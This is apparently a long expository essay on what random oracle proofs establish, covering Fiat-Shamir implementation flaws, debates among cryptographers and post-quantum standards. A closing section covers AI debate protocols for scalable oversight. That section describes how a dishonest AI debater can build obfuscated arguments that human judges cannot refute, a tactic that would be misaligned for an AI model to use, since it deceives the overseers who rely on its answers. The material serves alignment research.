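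Schnorr's signature scheme has had a random oracle proof since 1996, but a patent discouraged its use until 2008. A variant, Ed25519, appeared in 2011 and is now common in secure login software, and Bitcoin added Schnorr signatures in 2021. The best-known danger is reusing the random number k, which reveals the secret key. ECDSA has the same weakness, and Sony's reuse of k in it let hackers recover a PlayStation 3 signing key in 2010. Ed25519 avoids this by computing k from a secret and the message.

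Protocols that extend Schnorr's scheme have a worse record. In 2019 Drijvers and colleagues found errors in the security proofs of several multi-signature schemes, which let a group sign jointly, and described attacks on the schemes. Blind Schnorr signatures, where the signer does not see the message, had a proof that combined both ideal models with the assumption that a problem called ROS is hard. In 2020 cryptographers found a fast algorithm for ROS. With it, an attacker who opens 256 signing sessions at once on a 256-bit curve can obtain 257 signatures.

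### ML-KEM and ML-DSA

In August 2024, NIST published the post-quantum standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on a key, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both have proofs in the ordinary and the quantum random oracle model. According to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), both rely on the Module-LWE problem, a version of learning with errors with extra algebraic structure. ML-KEM is already in Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage, while fewer protocols use ML-DSA. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that ML-KEM protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, usually alongside an older algorithm.

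ML-KEM starts from a lattice encryption scheme that is secure only against eavesdroppers. The sender picks a random *m*, hashes it with public data to get both the shared key and the randomness for encryption, and encrypts *m* using that randomness. The receiver decrypts, repeats the encryption, and compares the result with the ciphertext received. If they differ, the receiver outputs a random-looking key instead of an error message, so an attacker can't learn from error messages as in Manger's attack.

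The sender's step in ML-KEM is essentially Encrypt-with-Hash. If obfuscation exists, no real hash function makes this transform secure for every encryption scheme. The known counterexample needs ciphertexts that contain a program, which ML-KEM's do not. Practical problems so far have come from software. In 2023 researchers found that several implementations, including the reference code, performed a division whose running time depended on secret data, which could leak the key.

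ML-DSA resembles Schnorr's scheme, except that the signer discards any response that would reveal something about the secret and starts again. In 2023, while preparing a computer-checked version of its security proof, Barbosa and colleagues found that the published proofs mishandled the discarded attempts. They repaired the proofs and confirmed the claimed security level, so the error was in the proofs rather than the scheme, as with OAEP.

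The hardness assumption has also been challenged. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems on the kind of lattice these standards use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of outside cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even for the smallest keys. The algorithm gains an advantage only as the lattice's structured blocks grow, but the standards keep these blocks at a fixed size and add more of them.

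### Mistakes in the Fiat-Shamir hash

Developers implementing the Fiat-Shamir transform have often left the statement being proved out of the hash, an error called weak Fiat-Shamir. In 2012 Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi found it in Helios, an online voting system, where it could in some circumstances let dishonest participants change the result. In April 2022 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed the same error in implementations of several proof systems, under the name Frozen Heart.

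Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov, in *Fiat-Shamir in the Wild*, explain how a forger exploits it in PLONK, a widely used proof system. PLONK's verifier combines the prover's messages and the public inputs into an equation between polynomials, and checks it at one random point. If the hash omits the public inputs, the forger can proceed as follows:

1. Choose arbitrary values for the prover's messages, which fixes all the challenges, including the point.
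2. Solve the equation for the value that the public-input polynomial must have at that point.
3. Choose public inputs that give it that value.

The forger cannot control every public input, so forgery requires at least one that can take an arbitrary value. Systems often have such an input, like the random number that private payment systems include to prevent double spending. On one blockchain, an attacker could have used the flaw to create unlimited money.

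Other mistakes have the same effect. SnarkJS, a library that nearly 5,400 GitHub projects used, computed some challenges from only the latest prover message. The flaw lasted from May 2021 to May 2023, and Nguyen and colleagues report that nobody knows whether it caused losses. Software for sharing a signing key among several parties put a fixed separator between the numbers in a list and hashed the resulting string. Since a number could contain the separator, two different lists could produce the same string and therefore the same challenge, whichever hash function was used. A dishonest participant could recover the shared key from a single signature.

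Several libraries removed a protection that the interactive protocol needed. To prove that h is a power of g, a prover sends g^ρ, receives a challenge c, and must answer with a τ for which g^τ = g^ρ·hᶜ. The safe version repeats this many times with one-bit challenges, but these libraries ran it once with a 256-bit challenge to save time. If g = h² and h is not a power of g, a cheater can answer every even c with τ = ρ + c/2 and so succeeds half the time. A cheat more useful to an attacker might work only once in 2³² attempts. A live verifier would catch the first failure, but with Fiat-Shamir the attacker can retry in private until one attempt works.

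Vulners' *EUVD-2026-36119* (2026) describes a flaw in Plonky3, a toolkit for building proof systems, that let an attacker construct different conversations with identical challenges. The flaw resembles the separator bug more than weak Fiat-Shamir, because the notice doesn't describe a statement missing from the hash input. Plonky3's maintainers have patched the flaw.

In the August 2026 draft of the internet specification, Orrù calls the transform "notoriously easy" to get wrong and blames the habit of specifying it anew for each protocol. The draft defines how software turns messages into bytes, requires a non-empty encoding of the statement before the first prover message, and supplies test values. The application still has to include the whole statement in that encoding.

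### The failures by cause

| Cause | Examples | Would the attack work with a random oracle? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proof | Schnorr multi-signatures | Yes |
| Wrong implementation | Helios, Frozen Heart, Plonky3, repeated k | Yes |
| Attack outside the model | Manger's error messages, ML-KEM timing | Yes |
| Broken hardness assumption | Blind Schnorr signatures | Yes |
| Failure of the idealization | MD5 collisions, length extension against Flickr, the 2025 GKR attack | No |

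The table omits the gaps in the OAEP and ML-DSA proofs because they led to no attack on either scheme. But a wrong proof sometimes misleads a designer. Koblitz and Menezes describe HMQV, a key-agreement protocol whose designer dropped a check on public keys because it seemed unnecessary for his proof. The proof was flawed, and some versions of HMQV were vulnerable to the attack that the check had prevented in an earlier protocol.

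The categories also overlap. Manger's attack is outside the model, but developers fixed it by changing the software. Bluetooth's pairing protocol is harder to place. The two devices exchange points on an elliptic curve, and the owner compares short codes that depend on a hash of the points' x-coordinates. Lindell's 2009 security proof treated the curve as an abstract group, whose elements have no coordinates, and assumed that the devices hash whole elements. In 2018 Biham and Neumann showed that an attacker between the devices can replace both y-coordinates with zero. The codes still match, and in many implementations both devices compute a key of zero 25 per cent of the time. We can blame the idealized group, or conclude that Lindell proved a slightly different protocol secure. Koblitz and Menezes take the attack as a sign that generic-group assumptions are much riskier than random oracles.

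A better hash function would have prevented the MD5 collisions and the length extension, but the GKR attack works with every hash function.

### When avoiding the oracle costs security

In *The Random Oracle Model*, a 2015 retrospective on the model's first twenty years, Koblitz and Menezes argued that there was no evidence that needing a random oracle in a proof indicates a real weakness in the protocol. They added that some attempts to avoid random oracles had produced protocols with weaknesses that the originals lacked.

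Two pairing-based signature schemes illustrate the trade-off between using a random oracle and making an assumption that is harder to justify. In the BLS scheme of 2001, the signature on *m* is H(*m*)ˣ, where x is the secret key, and the proof uses a random oracle and a standard Diffie-Hellman assumption. Boneh and Boyen's scheme of 2004, whose basic form signs a number *m* as g^(1/(x+m)), needs no random oracle. Its proof instead makes the harder-to-justify assumption that a certain problem stays hard even when the attacker receives g raised to many successive powers of x.

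Jao and Yoshida showed in 2009 that signatures give an attacker this extra information. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the signatures on 1 and 2, and let h be g raised to 1/((x+1)(x+2)). Since

1/((x+1)(x+2)) = 1/(x+1) − 1/(x+2),

the attacker can compute h as σ₁/σ₂. Similar identities give hˣ = σ₂²/σ₁ and h raised to x² as g·σ₁/σ₂⁴. With d signatures, the attacker can get h raised to every power of x up to xᵈ.

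Cheon had shown in 2006 how to use such a list to find x. If d divides p − 1, where p is the order of the group, then xᵈ has only (p − 1)/d possible values. A baby-step giant-step search finds the right one in about √(p/d) steps, and about √d more steps give x. For p near 2²⁵⁶ and d near 2⁵¹, this takes roughly 2¹⁰² steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ for an ordinary generic attack. The same attack on BLS would require a signature on gˣ, then on that signature, and so on. The hash prevents this, because nobody can find a message that hashes to gˣ.

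No signer will produce 2⁵¹ signatures for an attacker, and a larger group restores the lost security. The Boneh-Boyen proof was correct, but at the same group size its guarantee is weaker than that of BLS against known attacks. A designer who chose Boneh-Boyen only to avoid the random oracle would have given up measurable security to remove a risk that nobody knew how to exploit in BLS.

### What the record can support

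The record looks good for the random oracle, but it is hard to turn into a failure rate because nobody has agreed on what to count. PSS could count as one scheme, as thousands of programs, or as more than twenty years of use. Suppose we count families of schemes and find 20, with no failure of the idealization in any of them. If each family had the same independent chance of failing, a chance as high as 14 per cent would still produce this result 5 per cent of the time. The families are also not independent, since they share a few hash functions and similar proofs.

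Designers also choose natural schemes. The 1998 theorem concerns schemes that nobody would deploy, so their absence from the record isn't evidence against it. Experience with one kind of scheme also may not apply to another. Decades of experience with signatures didn't help anyone foresee the GKR attack, which appeared in proof systems that run programs supplied by users.

Attackers have had little reason to study how SHA-256 differs from a random oracle when an error message or a missing hash input offers an easier way in. A scheme's survival is more informative if we know how hard people tried to break it. CIRG asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems they failed to break, and how much effort they spent on each. The panel treats Anthropic's failure to improve attacks on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that systems based on them are secure.

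AI may make such tests more thorough. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system uses. Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), hopes that such work will give cryptographers real confidence in the problems that survive. But AI companies have so far reported mainly on the hard problems and ciphers rather than on the use of hash functions as random oracles.

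Some breaks never become public. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that only people with access to classified information can tell whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December. He also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules giving it a "first look" at later findings. Such rules would make the public record less complete.

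The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI places the weaknesses in "the underlying mathematics", which suggests a broken hardness assumption rather than a failed random oracle. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is valid and affects algorithms in use. The post-quantum standards, which the companies call unaffected, use SHA-3 functions in place of random oracles, so the announcement gives no sign of a problem with that substitution.

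The discovery may count as a different kind of failure for different proofs. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, doubts the security of 256-bit elliptic curves because of which algorithms the NSA's guidance flags. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautions that an algorithm is not necessarily insecure just because the NSA's recommended list omits it. If Valsorda is right and the attack is classical, the hardness assumption in the random oracle proof for Schnorr signatures would be false. For a proof in the generic group model, the same attack would be a failure of the idealization, because it would have to use the coordinates that the model leaves out.

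The companies wrote that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". But they are withholding their methods and have not listed the systems that resisted attack. Their statement therefore doesn't show whether anyone used the same models to look for schemes that fail because an attacker can read the hash function's code.

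## What an idealized proof is evidence for

Because the record of deployed schemes doesn't give a failure rate, anyone who relies on a random oracle proof needs an argument that connects the proof to the real scheme. Cryptographers still disagree about how strong that argument is. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) acknowledges that soundness with a random oracle does not, in general, carry over to real hash functions, but says cryptographers generally consider such proofs strong evidence, sufficient for many practical applications. *A Gentle Introduction to Blind signatures* (2025) says random oracle proofs "are not real proofs". Part of this disagreement comes from treating three different claims as one.

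### Three claims about one scheme

Given its hardness assumption, a random oracle proof establishes that a scheme is secure with a random oracle, which means that no generic attack on it exists. Users need the scheme to be secure with the particular hash function that engineers chose, but the proof does not establish this, or even that some real hash function would make the scheme secure.

If a scheme is secure with SHA-256, then some real hash function makes it secure. No other implication between the three claims holds. A scheme that fails with a random oracle can still be safe in practice. For example, a party might reveal its secret unless the hash of a message *m* equals SHA-256(*m*). With a random oracle, the party almost certainly reveals the secret on the first message, but with SHA-256 it never does. Goldreich makes the general point in a footnote to *On Post-Modern Cryptography*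 (2006).

| Scheme | Secure with a random oracle? | Secure with some real hash function? | Secure with SHA-256? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag made by hashing a key, then the message | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone knows, with SHA3-256 | No, because of length extension |
| The 1998 signature scheme | Yes | No | No |
| Full Domain Hash with RSA | Yes, if RSA is hard to invert | Yes, given obfuscation, if the forger names its target in advance | No known attack |
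| The party that reveals its secret unless the hashes match | No | Yes | Yes |

Bellare and Rogaway already treated the choice of hash function as a separate problem in 1993. Their thesis was that "significant assurance benefits" remain after the heuristic last step of replacing the random oracle with a real hash function, but they asked for a function with a conservative design and no exploitable structure inherited from its components. They advised against using MD5 or SHA unmodified. Their suggested alternatives included truncating the output, restricting the input length, and applying MD5 to the message written out twice.

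### The argument from generic attacks

The usual defence of random oracle proofs has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The proof excludes every generic attack.
2. Most attacks on schemes of this kind are generic.
3. Any weakness that remains must therefore involve the real hash function, so analysts should look for it there.

The first premise is true of any correct proof, as long as the hardness assumption holds and the attack stays within the security game. In *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, Damgård points out that even a loose reduction, though no help in choosing key sizes, shows that the design has no shortcut around the hard problem. Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack on the older RSA padding was such a shortcut, since it recovered messages without helping to invert RSA in general.

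However, which attacks count as generic depends on who can query the oracle in the model. Arnon and Yogev show this with a toy protocol. The prover chooses a circuit and claims that some secret input makes it output y. It commits to the input, receives a random challenge ρ, and then reveals the circuit and the input. The verifier accepts if the circuit outputs either y or a zero followed by ρ. The second option is useless against a live verifier, because the prover has to fix the circuit and the input before it learns ρ. After the Fiat-Shamir transform, ρ is a hash, and a cheating prover can choose a circuit that computes it.

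This attack doesn't exist in the usual model, where the circuit cannot query the oracle. In Arnon and Yogev's model the circuit can query it, and the attack succeeds against a truly random function. The attack counted as non-generic only because the usual model left out a computation that real circuits can perform. So a proof that "excludes every generic attack" may exclude much less than the phrase suggests.

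To support the second premise, defenders can point to the record of deployed schemes, where most known attacks would also have worked with a random oracle. But people tend to find these generic attacks first. Suppose that half of all flaws are generic, and that analysts find 80 per cent of the generic flaws within ten years but only 20 per cent of the others. Four fifths of the flaws found will then be generic, although only half of all flaws are. Most of the remaining flaws will be of the kind that a random oracle proof doesn't exclude.

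The phrase "schemes of this kind" is also unclear. Defenders usually mean natural schemes, as opposed to ones built to fail. Damgård calls naturalness very subjective and cites Nielsen's non-committing encryption scheme as a warning. That scheme looks natural, and nobody designed it to discredit the random oracle model, yet it fails with every real hash function.

If a random oracle proof is correct and its assumptions hold, any attack within its security game has to use something about the hash function besides its inputs and outputs. That doesn't mean the function has a defect. The attacks of 1998 and 2025 work with every efficient hash function because they need only its code, so studying SHA-256 by itself would not have revealed them.

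The word "generic" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. In a note on the 1998 paper by Canetti and colleagues, Goldreich wrote that the paper refutes the belief that a random oracle proof rules out "generic attacks". He must have meant attacks that work with every hash function, since a proof does rule out attacks that use the function only through its inputs and outputs.

Analysts therefore have to examine both the function and every place where its code can enter the system. Khovratovich and colleagues conclude that any guarantee for the GKR protocol would have to depend on how a circuit is written, not only on what it computes.

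### Three conclusions from the same theorem

Canetti and colleagues agreed on their theorem but not on its significance, and ended the paper with a separate conclusion by each author.

Ran Canetti called the random oracle method a bad abstraction. Every security analysis leaves something out, such as the operating system or the user interface. Cryptographers accept this because they believe that if the simplified protocol is secure, a secure implementation exists, even if it is hard to find. That belief does not hold for the random oracle method. Canetti also called the method a bad predictor, since practically any protocol can be changed slightly so that it stays just as secure in the model but has no secure implementation.

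He thought random oracle proofs also lose a guarantee that standard-model proofs give. If a standard-model proof bases a protocol on the Diffie-Hellman problem, anyone who breaks the protocol can also solve a problem people have studied for decades. With a random oracle proof, someone might break every implementation of the protocol and learn nothing about Diffie-Hellman. The security of each protocol then becomes a new problem, which reductions were supposed to prevent.

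Oded Goldreich argued that every deduction in science needs a rigorous justification, and that nobody had justified the step from a random oracle to a real function. He accepted the random oracle model as a sanity check, meaning that a designer should discard a scheme that fails in the model but should not take a pass as evidence that an implementation is secure. He advised leaving proofs in the model out of papers for the time being, because so many readers misunderstood them.

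Goldreich is right that we can't deduce a design's security from an idealized proof, but his view that the proof isn't evidence of security is harder to defend. If checking for such a proof rejects many insecure designs and few secure ones, a design that passes is more likely to be secure than an untested one. Passing would be no evidence only if insecure designs passed as often as secure ones.

Shai Halevi thought a good theory should explain why the method seemed to work so well, and the theorem made him uneasy because it did the opposite. He considered three explanations for the method's apparent success. The first was pure luck, which he dismissed. The second was that attacks might still come, though he expected this to look less likely with every year that passed without one. The third was that the schemes in use might share some unidentified feature that makes them safe. That feature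 would have to distinguish a good scheme from the slightly altered version that fails.

Later work supports different explanations for different schemes. The GKR attack suggests that the success was partly illusory for proof systems that run user-supplied programs. For some other Fiat-Shamir protocols, cryptographers have found that a small program can compute the one challenge a cheating prover could answer, which may help explain their success.

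Halevi's practical conclusion was the most favourable of the three. He called the method a very useful "engineering tool" and much preferred standards based on schemes with random oracle proofs to those based on schemes without them. But he warned that such a proof could never be "the end of the road".

### The quarrel over "provable security"

Koblitz and Menezes (2004), in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, extended the dispute to security proofs in general. They argued that the theorem-proof style of mathematics has limited relevance to cryptography and often leads to confusing and misleading papers. In some cases, they thought there were intuitive but convincing reasons to reject what a formal proof seemed to show.

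They were still comfortable with the random oracle. According to Goldreich, they took the contrived counterexamples as a sign that attempts to find natural ones had failed. His 2006 reply defended rigorous proofs and attacked the random oracle, so neither side was simply for or against formal methods.

Goldreich argued that intuition is especially unreliable in cryptography because attackers look for situations that the designer did not imagine. He wrote that Koblitz and Menezes could not identify which structural property of the oracle the known proofs use, and so had no basis for saying that a hash function would do as well. Similar-looking problems can behave very differently. For example, factoring polynomials is easy, but cryptographers believe that factoring large integers is infeasible. Goldreich objected to presenting a random oracle proof as a reason to believe that a scheme is secure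 with a particular hash function. He would not have objected to stating that claim as a plain conjecture.

Goldreich also defended contrived counterexamples. Suppose someone defines an encryption scheme as secure if nobody can recover the whole message from the ciphertext. A scheme that encrypts only the second half of each message meets this definition. Nobody would use such a scheme, but it shows that the definition is wrong. He added that a concern that is contrived in one setting can be natural in another. Attacks with unrestricted access to decryptions once seemed contrived but later harmed real systems.

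A single counterexample such as half-encryption can refute a definition, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that a random oracle proof makes security more likely, because that claim allows exceptions. Koblitz and Menezes's argument has a similar problem. Researchers' failure to publish a natural counterexample is evidence only if they tried hard to find one, and Goldreich, who co-wrote the 1998 paper, implied that he had not.

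Goldreich thought that the random oracle model had done more harm than good, and he proposed to abolish it. At the very least, he wanted a fierce warning that security in the model gives no indication of security outside it. He compared the model to the bronze serpent in the Bible, which Moses made to cure snakebites and King Hezekiah had destroyed centuries later because people had begun to worship it.

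Damgård took a position between the two. He agreed with Goldreich that designers should aim for proofs. Critics complained that designers add unnecessary parts to a scheme just to make a proof work, but Damgård answered that such a part may be what stops an attack nobody has thought of. He considered a random oracle proof "better than nothing" and useful as a sanity check, but much preferred a proof that doesn't rely on a random oracle.

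Unlike Goldreich, Damgård was relaxed about people using schemes whose justification is incomplete. His main example concerns an attacker who records the encrypted traffic on a network and then breaks into some of the computers, choosing each one based on what it has read so far. It seems obvious that the attacker learns only the messages sent to those computers, but for ordinary public-key encryption nobody had proved this or found an attack. Non-committing encryption had a proof, but known versions were much less efficient and required the sender and receiver to interact. Most practitioners used ordinary encryption, and Damgård saw nothing wrong with that if they understood the extra risk. He asked theoreticians to help estimate such risks, "even if it means making guesses".

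### How much a proof lowers the risk

Such an estimate depends on how often designs are insecure and how often an insecure design has a generic flaw, and nobody has measured either. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 per cent of designs are insecure and that 80 per cent of those have a generic flaw. Out of 1,000 designs, 800 would then be secure, 160 would have a generic flaw, and 40 would have only flaws that depend on the real hash function.

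No correct proof exists for the 160. If designers find proofs for all of the other 840, 40 of those will still be insecure, so a proof lowers the chance that a design is insecure from 20 per cent to 4.8 per cent.

In general, if a fraction p of designs is insecure and a fraction g of those has a generic flaw, the chance that a proved design is insecure is p(1 − g)/(1 − pg). Equivalently, a proof multiplies the odds of insecurity by 1 − g, whatever the value of p. In the example, the odds fall from 1 to 4 (200 insecure designs to 800 secure ones) to 1 to 20 (40 to 800).

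Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Assumption | Proved designs that are insecure |
|---|---|
| Four fifths of insecure designs have a generic flaw | 4.8% |
| Only half of them do | 11.1% |
| Four fifths do, but a quarter of these have a wrong proof that nobody has noticed | 9.1% |
| Four fifths do among honest designs, but an adversary supplies one design in ten | 15.9% |

The second row corresponds to the earlier example, in which half of all flaws but four fifths of known flaws were generic. The third row reflects the main concern of Koblitz and Menezes, who were still collecting examples of deficient protocol descriptions and inadequate definitions in 2019. With these numbers, wrong proofs leave as many insecure designs in use as the idealization does.

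The last row assumes that the adversary always plants a non-generic flaw. A dishonest supplier has a strong incentive to do so if customers insist on a proof, and the 1998 technique works for almost any scheme. If every flaw in a group of designs is non-generic, g is zero and the proof rules out none of them. A customer who thought there was a 20 per cent chance that a supplier had planted a flaw should still think so after reading a correct proof.

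The dispute is therefore partly about how designs are selected. Halevi was thinking of standards, which committees choose from designs by people trying to make them secure, and g may well be high for those standards. Canetti was judging the method by all the protocols someone could write, and almost every good protocol has an altered version that fails. Both could be right about the designs they had in mind.

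In the university course *CS 594*, Block (2026) introduces the random oracle model with the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. The remark applies less well to cryptography than to ordinary statistics, because an attacker may look for the places where the model is wrong.

An attacker on an ordinary signature scheme can choose messages but not the scheme, and the proof already allows for any choice of messages. With GKR, the attacker may also be able to choose the circuit. Justin Thaler and Canetti disagreed about the danger of the 2025 attack because they had different expectations about which programs people would use. Canetti told Quanta Magazine that "nobody in their right mind" would have designed the older counterexamples, but that relying on Fiat-Shamir for everything else had been "a leap of faith". Even Thaler said he would not sleep well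 until researchers had clarified how dangerous the attack is. Gjøsteen found results of this kind "hard to interpret".

Even with agreement about selection, Goldreich would still object that the percentages are made up, and Halevi would still want to know why the surviving schemes are secure.

A richer model can raise g, because it turns some non-generic attacks into generic ones that a proof can exclude. Suppose that 20 of the 40 remaining flaws involve circuits that compute the hash. A proof in a model where circuits can query the oracle would exclude those too, leaving 20 insecure designs out of 820, or 2.4 per cent. Arnon and Yogev claim this kind of benefit for their modified transform, since any successful attack on it would have to depart from known techniques. The improvement again depends on who chooses the design, because an adversary who knows the richer model can look for a flaw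 that it doesn't cover.

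## Ideal overseers: proofs that treat human judgement as an oracle

In alignment theory, the ideal component is often a person. People cannot check everything an advanced AI system produces, so researchers design procedures in which a person answers a few simple questions and AI systems do the rest of the work. The theorems about these procedures treat the person as an oracle whose answers are correct.

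### Debate and PSPACE

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems against each other. Given a question, the systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's false statements.

A theorem from complexity theory supports the idea. A judge with polynomial time can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check, by reading one expert's written argument. The same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE when two experts debate optimally. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

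Suppose debater A claims that a computation of 2⁵⁰ steps ends in "yes", and debater B disagrees:

1. A states the contents of the computer's memory at the halfway point.
2. If the answer is wrong, at least one half of the computation contains an error. B picks that half.
3. A states the memory halfway through the chosen half, and they repeat.

After 50 rounds a single step remains, and the judge checks it. If A has made an error, an honest B can always steer the debate to it, while an honest A leaves B no error to find. But an honest debater may have to run all 2⁵⁰ steps to know what to say, which is possible only because the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes an extension to NEXP, a still larger class that includes problems with exponentially long solutions. The extension uses cross-examination, in which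 a debater questions a copy of its opponent that has not seen the rest of the debate, and it also requires debaters with unlimited computing power.

### One question for the judge

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes the need for the honest side to have unlimited computing power. It models human judgement as a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. The task is a set of instructions, M, some of which call for judgement. In one example, a researcher wants to combine existing studies on caffeine and student learning, and one instruction is to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw.

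The simplest version of their protocol has three steps:

1. A writes out the whole computation, including the answers it predicts people would give.
2. B points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

If A's answer is false, some step must be wrong, and B can find it by carrying out the instructions itself. A computation that involves a million human judgements therefore needs only one from a real person. The debaters' predictions of human answers don't add to this number, because they come from what the models have already learned. After training, no human judgements are needed, and users trust A's output unless B objects.

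People disagree with one another, so a more realistic oracle answers "yes" with some probability. If A misstates that probability slightly at each of many steps, no single step looks wrong, but the final answer may change. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by requiring M to be K-Lipschitz, which means that changing every answer's probability by at most δ changes the probability of a final "yes" by at most K·δ.

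For such an M with T steps, they prove that the honest debater needs time on the order of K²·T·log T and the judge needs on the order of K² human answers. The judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate widens the gap. The dishonest debater may use unlimited computing power.

In the protocol, A states a probability for each answer, and the two debaters together generate the random number that decides it, so neither controls the outcome. If B challenges a step, the judge puts that question to people r times and rejects A's claim if the share of "yes" answers is too far from the stated probability. The published protocol sets r = 192·d²·ln 100, where d is 150·K rounded up. For K = 1,

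r = 192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

The "constant" number of judgements is thus about 20 million answers to a single question, enough to check a probability to within a sixth of a percentage point. "Constant" means only that the number does not grow with the length of the computation. The proof's constants are not optimized. Replacing its bound on sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard, tighter bound, gives the same reliability with about 3.3 million answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean, with different constants, and advise readers to trust the Lean constants if in doubt.

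The Lipschitz condition is a more serious restriction than the constants. Suppose M sends 1,000 questions to the oracle and outputs "yes" only if every answer is "yes". Lowering the probability of each "yes" answer from 1 to 0.9999 lowers the probability that M outputs "yes" from 1 to about 0.905, a change roughly 950 times as large. K is therefore close to 1,000, and the formula gives about 20 trillion judgements to check a computation that uses 1,000. The theorem saves work only when K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

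*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how many bits of the debate transcript the judge has to inspect, and finds that this number can stay small even for complex tasks.

### Why the black box matters

Complexity theory seems to offer something better than debate, because it needs only one expert instead of two. In the early 1990s Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, which means that a polynomial-time judge can settle every problem in PSPACE by questioning a single expert with random challenges.

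The proof rewrites the computation as polynomials, as the GKR protocol does. This requires a formula for every step, and nobody has a formula for human judgement. Suppose we want to know whether an oracle answers "yes" to an even number of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible 100-bit questions. A computer with little memory could count the "yes" answers one at a time. A judge with one expert can't settle it, because the expert can lie about a single answer and the judge will almost certainly never ask that question. A judge with two debaters can. Debater A states the count for each half of the questions, debater B picks the half with the wrong count, and after 100 rounds of this the judge asks the oracle the one question that remains.

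Richard Chang, Oded Goldreich and colleagues proved in 1994 that IP = PSPACE is false relative to a random oracle, with probability one. This refuted the random oracle hypothesis, put forward by Charles Bennett and John Gill in 1981, which held roughly that two complexity classes are equal exactly when they are equal relative to almost every random oracle. The hypothesis concerns complexity classes, not the security of protocols, but it failed for a reason that resembles the flaw in the 1998 signature scheme. Both depend on real computations having code, which helps the attacker in the signature scheme and the judge in Shamir's theorem.

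The debate theorem avoids this problem because it holds for every oracle, random or not. A human rater whose answers depend only on the question would satisfy the theorem's definition of an oracle, whereas no hash function satisfies the definition of a random oracle. The theorem idealizes the raters by counting as correct whatever M outputs when it uses their answers. If the raters share a misconception, the protocol reproduces it. The theorem also assumes that an honest debater can predict the raters' answers accurately, and that those answers do not depend on the style of argument.

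### Obfuscated arguments

In the 2023 protocol, A has to write out an argument that people could check in full, and that argument may be too long to write. The halving protocol avoids this by expanding only one branch, but it is unsafe when the honest debater has limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano found this problem when they ran debates about physics problems with people as both debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could locate the error.

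A simple version of the trick uses a number N from cryptography that is the product of two large secret primes. A fast test shows that N is not prime, without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime, splits the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that this is false, but to pick a range that does contain one, it would have to locate a factor, which would break RSA. If it guesses, it will probably pick a range that contains no factor and lose.

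Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat debate, since a judge might notice how much easier the honest proof is to check. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build a misleading one, the dishonest debater repeatedly picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater ends up with either a true claim to defend or a set of false assumptions that support its answer.

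Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano published two that each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a claim to favour the honest side. They concluded that debate can be trusted only when the argument is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it has many flaws.

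### Prover-estimator debate

A protocol first published in 2025 removes the need to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two systems different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into q subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
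4. The prover breaks that subclaim down in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left.

The prover earns a reward when it correctly predicts the direction in which the estimator's probability for a claim conflicts with the estimator's probabilities for the claim's parts. In the last round, the human's answer replaces the estimator's probabilities for the parts.

In the false argument that N is prime, neither the estimator nor the prover can tell which of the ten ranges contains a factor, so the estimator gives each a one in ten chance of containing it. Whichever range the prover picks, the claim that it contains no factor is probably true and the estimate is off by only a tenth, so the prover gains little. Further rounds of obfuscation shrink the error again.

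But the estimator can use the same tactic against an honest argument. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 subclaims, all of them true, and the estimator treats exactly one as false, with each equally likely to be the false one. It then gives each subclaim a probability of 99%, which is only one percentage point too low, but gives the conclusion a probability of zero.

The theorem therefore needs a stability assumption. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ·ε chance of being wrong. The argument with 100 necessary subclaims has ρ = 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast it with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies must be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

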